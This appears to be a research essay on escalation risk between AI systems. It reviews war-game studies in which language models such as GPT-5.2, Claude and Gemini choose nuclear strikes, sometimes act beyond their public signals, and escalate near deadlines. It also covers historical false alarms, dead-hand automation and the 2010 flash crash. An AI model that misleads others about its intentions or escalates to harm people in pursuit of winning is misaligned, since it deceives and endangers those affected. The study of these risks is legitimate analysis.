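The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to attribute others' actions to character instead of circumstances. But suspicion was often reasonable. When Claude took actions scoring between 200 and 500, it went beyond its public signal 70% of the time, and accidents could explain only a minority of those cases. GPT-5.2 substantially exceeded its signals only about 10% of the time, so an accident was a much more plausible explanation for its sudden escalations.

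A confession would also have been hard to believe, because a side that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing. The models could not inspect each other's records or code, so they could judge a rival only by its past behaviour. AI factions that could use tamper-proof records to prove an attack was accidental might avoid some of this escalation.

Playing an identical opponent did not reliably prevent nuclear escalation either. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, but two copies of Claude reached nuclear escalation by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. Unlike the matching programs in Tennenholtz's model, these copies couldn't read each other's code.

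### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, both sides knew that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and that the side holding more territory at that point would win. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against copies of themselves.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
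|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline, and the median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900. It reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 17% of the open-ended games and all of the deadline games.

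In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It judged a nuclear strike extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited strike and won.

A rival's past behaviour is a poor guide when its incentives are about to change, and GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict its shift from restraint to escalation. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning, with a lead of 3.98 points, and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game at once. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

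GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final warning in one game and, in the other, a series of battlefield strikes that it described as limited to military targets. A few of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text contradicts them. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a deadline game.

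These results come from very few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though not a negligible one. The average actions of Claude and Gemini barely changed, so Payne found a strong deadline effect in one model, not a general feature of language models. He cautions that newer versions may behave differently.

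### Deadlines and thinking time

A deadline in Payne's game is a last turn that the models know about in advance. They went through the same steps of assessment, prediction and decision on that turn as on the first, so the deadline didn't give them less time to think. The game therefore can't show whether a shorter decision window makes AI systems more aggressive.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is more directly relevant to the danger that a faction will attack before its rival's backups are ready. That faction faces a deadline even if it has the equivalent of years to think. The behaviour suggests that some AI systems would gamble in that position after a long period of restraint, much as players in the laboratory games were most tempted to cheat near the end.

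The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, as Payne acknowledges. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise of a new power, where the main danger was looking weak. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government, and the briefing for one of these included the line "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these descriptions as well as to the deadline.

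Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He adds that in earlier rounds with no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though the briefing said survival depended on striking first. That supports his interpretation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

A later benchmark gives a rough idea of how much wording alone matters. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, in 76 crises. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase for any model was 8.3 points, and five of the eight showed no significant change.

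These shifts are much smaller than the one Payne found, which makes it less likely that alarming language explains his whole result. However, the benchmark involved only a single decision, so it can't reproduce the position of a player that has been losing ground for 14 turns.

In one of Payne's deadline scenarios, which resembles a decision about an attack warning, the models were briefed that their rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude pointed out significant gaps in its intelligence, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Gemini, in a game against GPT-5.2, concluded that it was running out of time to act and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Models can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar warnings even when they have time to reason.

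A direct test of the two hypotheses about speed would keep one scenario fixed and vary how much the models could reason before each move. It would also let them give something up, such as territory, to check the rival's intentions. Payne's game did neither. If more reasoning in such a test led to more checks and fewer mistaken attacks, that would support the view that fast thinking makes factions safer.

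In a 2020 war game at the RAND Corporation, people commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The game is only partial evidence about AI factions, because people still made the strategic decisions, which an AI faction would also make quickly.

### The dispute over where escalation comes from

Payne attributes much of the behaviour to the models themselves. He suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the pressure of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. His suspicion fits Rivera's simulations, in which the one model without RLHF was the most aggressive. Payne can't confirm it because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training.

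Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

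In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game then turned nuclear. They suggest that the goals written into a game may cause the escalation, rather than anything in the models' character. But they ran each version only a few times and concede that they can't separate the causes. The first two versions differed from Payne's game in at least two ways, the lack of assigned goals and the free choice of moves, and either could explain why they stayed calm.

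If League and Dawson are right, a language model advising a government might be fairly safe as long as nobody told it to win. But an AI faction has goals of its own by definition. If those goals required it to settle a dispute on its own terms, it would be in the same position as Red.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, has a similar suspicion. The Decoder quotes her: "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

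League and Dawson offer some support for this explanation from another set of games. When they had models replay the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have been repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Payne's two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so his models could have been repeating Cold War strategy in the same way. He answers that the three models played the same countries very differently, which they presumably wouldn't have done if they were all repeating the same strategy.

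Training text can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 sometimes held back and sometimes attacked after training on the same text. The text may instead determine what a model does once it has a reason to escalate. A model trained on many accounts of nuclear threats and few of successful retreats will more readily produce a plan to threaten than a plan to retreat.

League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap experiment to separate these explanations. It would run one version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it picks moves from a list. Until someone does this, the high rates of nuclear use in simulations are weak evidence about how AI systems would behave under other rules.

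Panda and Reddie also object that games between language models show nothing about human judgement, which war games exist to study. This objection matters less for AI factions, because machines would make the decisions. The artificial setting is a more serious problem. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

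### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Small changes to a model's instructions and settings can make it much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated one of Rivera's scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some runs they changed its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and in others they added short instructions. They ran each version ten times.

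| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| 50 words of advice on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The effect of temperature suggests that part of the escalation was random. A model with many possible actions will occasionally pick an extreme one, and other nations then react to it. A lower temperature makes this less frequent. Nuclear attacks were rare even without any changes, at roughly six across the ten runs, and the instruction to think about de-escalation eliminated them. But some escalation remained in every version. On the last simulated day, the two most effective changes had reduced the score by only about 40%.

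Of all these experiments, the two instructions to reflect come closest to varying how much a model thinks. Both asked the model to reflect privately in up to 250 words before acting, but the instruction about de-escalation reduced the score twice as much as the other. The subject of the reflection therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reflects at all.

In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University found that language models with explicit reasoning cooperated less in economic games than models without it. The games didn't simulate crises, and a model that keeps more money for itself won't necessarily start a war. But the result counts against assuming that a faster reasoner would use its extra thinking to find a peaceful solution, since it might look for a better way to win instead.

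Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They base this on results from one small model, and they assume a human user who wants less escalation and can change the model's settings. An AI faction has no such user. It could make the same changes itself, but its rival would need a way to verify that it had.

### How predictable the models are

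AI factions that can't verify each other's code might try to predict each other from experience with similar models, but so far that looks unreliable. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four exercises, three on international tensions and one on a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second, when they also agreed less with each other.

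All six models also chose more severe actions in the second round, although none of the exercises was a nuclear crisis with a deadline. The models mostly cited cooperation, stability and reducing risk to justify their choices. A rival that relied only on these explanations could easily miss the change in behaviour.

The same model often gives different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others.

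Across the crisis scenarios, the models chose one of the two nuclear options between 8% and 23% of the time. Almost all of these choices were threats, and each model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Payne's figure of 95% is much higher, partly because he counted games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and how each side reacted to the other.

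The role a model played affected its choices more than the added warnings did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, since real states differ in their nuclear policies. But the difference does mean that a model's record in one role may be of little use in predicting what it would do in another.

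Such inconsistency makes it harder to check a rival by simulating it. Suppose a rival would attack in one out of five runs of the same situation. A faction that simulated it once would see no attack 80% of the time. It would need 14 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which it might not have time for in a short decision window. A rival that wanted others to trust it could lower its sampling temperature so that it almost always gave the same answer. One simulation would then reveal much more, provided the faction could reproduce exactly what the rival was seeing.

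## False alarms in nuclear warning and air defence

Military crews, unlike the language models in those simulations, have had to judge alarms they thought might be real, sometimes in about a minute. No known nuclear alarm has led to a launch, but air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The picture came from NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and went to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles.

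The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. This corrects the popular explanation, which Montoya and Kemp repeat, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure and didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by US government auditors, notes that NORAD built a separate test facility after the alarm.

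The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to declare that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received some data straight from the sensors, had doubts much sooner. According to a declassified account from the National Security Archive, these direct lines exposed anomalies in less than 60 seconds. So even if the simulation included data that seemed to confirm the attack, as Montoya and Kemp say, it didn't fool the people who could check the sensors. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

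The 1980 alarms came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

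At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would have left only a few minutes to respond. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200. The alert lasted about half an hour.

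The radars and satellites had detected nothing. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, duty officers therefore suspected a fault from the start. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack and differed between command posts. The same component had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May, and it caused another on 6 June, after engineers had installed software meant to catch the error.

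The best-known story about the 1979 false alarm is probably about one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches. Many accounts date this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles both fit the June alarm much better.

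If Gates's second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation while the duty officers, who had less authority than he did but more of the evidence, already suspected a fault.

These alarms were a small part of the warning system's work. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. None led to a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

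Two of the four arose from real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said afterwards that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The other came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. The possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the impact points were known.

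### The Soviet satellites and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and others would decide whether to retaliate, though some popular versions suggest that he had to decide whether to launch.

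Petrov told BBC News in 2013 that he had not been certain the alarm was false until 23 minutes had passed and no missiles had landed. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The timing made the alarm more dangerous. Since 1981, the KGB's main objective had been to avoid missing signs of a Western nuclear attack, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). Soviet leaders who already feared a first strike might have found the warning more believable than Petrov did.

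On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising off Norway. It was carrying scientific instruments, but it looked like a submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Moscow in perhaps ten minutes. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. They kept tracking the rocket until it was clearly not heading for Russia.

According to Inter Press Service, President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. There is little public evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that he was minutes from ordering a strike, and most of it comes from what Yeltsin and other Russians said afterwards. The warning system correctly detected a rocket, but people had failed to pass on the notice that would have identified it.

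### Air defence

Air-defence crews often have less time than nuclear commanders, and they may be killed if they wait. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner hadn't answered the ship's radio warnings. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

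The ship's computer correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but members of the crew reported a descending fighter jet. The investigators attributed this to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to read the data as confirming it. The misreading was mainly a human error, although the display design made it easier, since the large screens didn't show altitude and the crew had to read it from a smaller one.

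The Patriot shootings of 2003 began with machine errors. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

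On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the crew was ordered to bring the launchers to "ready". The order was meant only to prepare the battery to fire, but the battery was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to start the attack.

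In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force examined the shootings and noted that friendly flights in the war had outnumbered Iraqi ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, false targets can easily outnumber real ones, as in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

### Human delay or better sensors

American officials credited people with preventing disaster. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible response to a false warning. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had failed in June 1980 but that people had judged the information correctly. They also concluded that the United States had never been close to launching a nuclear war.

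The reader who debated weapon speed with Ruhl on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that, with more and better sensors, automated systems would clear most false alarms before a person had to decide anything. The reader suggested that Petrov might never have seen a warning in 1983 if the Soviet Union had had more satellites. Ruhl agreed that automation could lengthen the time people have to decide in this way, but thought this would depend on governments making good choices.

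| Case | Source of the error | Time to decide | What refuted the alarm, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | Test data on live screens | Under 30 minutes | Direct sensor data |
| United States, June 1980 | Faulty chip | A few minutes | Direct sensor data and inconsistent numbers |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Satellite mistook sunlight for missiles | Under 30 minutes | Small number of missiles, then no impact |
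| Russia, 1995 | Notice of a real launch not passed on | Perhaps 10 minutes | Continued radar tracking |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Under 4 minutes | The ship's own altitude data |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified an aircraft | About 1 minute | Change in flight path, or data from other units |

The American alarms mostly support the argument for sensors. People compared the warnings with the sensor data, which they could do only because the data reached them by another route. A computer could have made the same comparison. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked outgoing messages against the original data, and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent out a count of attacking missiles.

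SAC's duty officer had little room for judgement, because standing instructions were to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, even a doubtful one. After the alarms, SAC told the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater thought the early alert prudent, since bombers need time to escape and starting their engines doesn't commit them to an attack.

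Petrov's case is the best evidence for the value of human hesitation. He had no second sensor that could immediately confirm or rule out an attack, so he relied on his judgement of what a real one would look like, and he was proved right when no missiles arrived. Better satellites might well have prevented the alarm, but warning systems have to operate with the sensors available at the time.

Another officer might not have hesitated. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes experiments that put people in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system advising them. It reports evidence of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice. The Tornado's destruction shows that a crew trained to trust its system can shoot down a friendly aircraft.

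The Norwegian rocket incident supports waiting, though the extra evidence came from the same kind of sensor rather than from anyone's intuition. A short delay or a link to other units would probably have prevented the attack on the Tornado. The *Vincennes* case counts against both arguments in their simple forms, because the ship's sensors were right and the crew's errors led to the attack.

More sensors can also cause more false alarms, unless the system requires them to agree. Hart and Goldwater explain that missile-warning satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up natural phenomena that looked like launches.

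An AI faction could compare its data feeds in milliseconds, so it could have dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost as soon as they began, instead of after a minute or more. It could also have noticed quickly that five missiles were too few for a first strike. But it would still have had to wait for the Norwegian rocket's course to become clear. These cases suggest that fast reasoning makes factions safer mainly when the evidence against an alarm has already arrived.

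But a machine that skipped the comparison and launched whenever NORAD's processed data showed an attack would have launched four times in seven months, including on 28 May, when the false reading lasted six seconds. Also requiring direct confirmation from two kinds of sensors would have prevented all four launches.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that the American safeguards were as good as officials claimed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the false alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries.

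Each side's precautions could also have alarmed the other. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own forces on alert, starting a chain reaction. An official gave no assurance that they wouldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Four peaceful endings are weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. If each of the four main nuclear alarms had a 50% chance of starting a war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 6% of the time. The record is also biased towards peaceful endings, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to study it. The air-defence cases have the opposite bias, because they are famous for having gone wrong and nobody has a comparable record of the times when a crew correctly held fire.

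In every nuclear case, people would also have had to approve a launch, and missiles would have taken minutes to arrive. The record can't show how reliably a machine would have handled the same alarms alone, or whether it could have finished its checks within one second.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and destroy their communications before they could order a response. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter worked in this order:

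1. Someone activated the system.
2. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker.

The officer could then launch special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos. In most historical accounts, a person had to switch Perimeter on and people in the bunker had to take the final step, although popular accounts often describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. The historical accounts rely heavily on interviews with former Soviet officials. Horowitz notes disagreement about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and Russian records that might settle the matter remain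 secret.

Petrov had to judge whether an attack was happening. The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have received launch authority only after the system had indicated that an attack had happened and that their leaders were dead. They could perhaps have refused to launch, but they would have had little information to challenge what the system indicated.

Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, which is much stronger than a missile warning. Neither the false attack displayed on screens in 1979 nor the sunlight mistaken for missiles in 1983 would have supplied it. Perimeter could also have made Soviet leaders more patient. If retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less to lose by waiting for stronger evidence before launching. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might still have produced a false signal, leaving the bunker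 crew as the last check.

### Automatic retaliation as a threat

Automatic retaliation can also make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war may back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare handing the decision to a computer with throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The computer will carry out the threat whatever the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

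Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter nuclear attack. Advocates of automation argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave too little time for a human response. But according to Schwartz and Horowitz, even among scholars who are relatively optimistic about automation, nearly all see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

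Schwartz and Horowitz used three survey experiments, first released in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, to test whether people find automated threats more believable. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

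The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled threat. In the automated-threat group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% in the other group. More than 40% of each group still supported crossing it.

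This version stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment, in February 2024, dropped that sentence and the matching one about Putin's control. Its roughly 1,060 participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 British members of Parliament, who each judged both versions. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but on average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

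Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, since nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis. Alternatively, the politicians may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. No one has tested either explanation directly yet, and the sample was small.

Participants in the first experiment also thought an accidental nuclear attack was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation. Among the members of Parliament, automation made no significant difference to this estimate. The public's worry seems reasonable, because the imaginary system would launch on a signal from early-warning sensors, and sunlight has triggered false missile warnings from such sensors.

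The experiments leave out much of the difficulty of making such a threat believable, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real rival might suspect a bluff or a hidden override, and AI factions would have the same problem. Each would already expect the other's decisions to be automatic, so it would need to verify whether the rival's program could still reverse a decision.

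An AI faction that wanted a believable threat could follow Perimeter's example and tie retaliation to actual damage instead of a warning. This would avoid most of the false alarms described here, though the faction would need to know who caused the damage.

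## Automated trading as a record of machine-speed interaction

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) recounts that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial transactions in the early 2000s. Programs now handle most of them and respond to each other's orders without a person approving each step, whereas any launch in the nuclear false alarms would have needed human approval. Trading is therefore probably the longest record of competing automated systems acting on each other at machine speed.

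### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, later analysed every E-mini trade that day, using records that showed which trading account made each one.

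At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the seller was Waddell & Reed. Its selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule made the program sell more when other programs traded more. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If the buyers then resell contracts among themselves and the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

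Automated traders resold contracts quickly. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell all day while holding very little. In the three days before the crash, these accounts made about a third of trades by volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, so the fast traders could absorb only a small part of that before reselling. Near the end of the fall, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

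No rule obliged anyone to keep buying, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused that drop. Over the whole episode, the main share indexes fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, leaving them 9% to 10% down on the day.

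The exchange's computer then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new starting price. The price steadied and began to recover soon afterwards, and by 3:08 p.m. it had nearly returned to its pre-drop level.

Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but it is a long time for programs that send orders within milliseconds. The pause let offers to buy build up before anyone could sell into them. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without it.

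The pause also covered only the E-mini. Many investors had left standing orders to sell a share if its price fell to a certain level, and those orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Later that month the SEC was working with the exchanges on a pause for any single stock whose price moved too far. A pause between two AI factions could fail in the same way if it covered only one kind of attack.

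### Disputed causes

Waddell & Reed disputed that its order was to blame, saying that its orders made up about 1% of the day's volume and were not disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. But volume is a poor measure of the order's effect, because it counts a contract again each time fast traders pass it back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, many times what the fast traders were willing to hold.

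Other researchers have studied markets beyond the E-mini. Traders normally keep a share's price the same across markets by buying it where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that this trading broke down and left the large seller dependent on the few buyers in its own market, though they call their evidence suggestive. According to an article on their study in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the stocks whose prices first diverged across markets were also the first to crash.

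The role of the fast traders is also disputed. The Los Angeles Times wrote that computerised traders "panicked and stopped trading", but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, while the slower intermediaries responded differently than before. In a 2014 version of the study, they concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else.

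If that is right, the fast traders could have made the crash worse without any of their programs malfunctioning. A test of one of these programs on an ordinary day would have shown the same behaviour. This is a problem for AI factions that rely on inspecting each other's code, since two programs can each work as intended and still be dangerous together. An inspection would have to cover how the programs respond to each other, including in conditions new to both.

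### Races measured in microseconds

Crashes are rare, but automated traders race each other all day. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £100, and public news then makes the share worth £101. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while others try to buy at the old price, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first.

Ordinary market data don't show which traders lost a race to act on the same price, because failed orders don't change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including failed orders. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but made up about 22% of trading volume.

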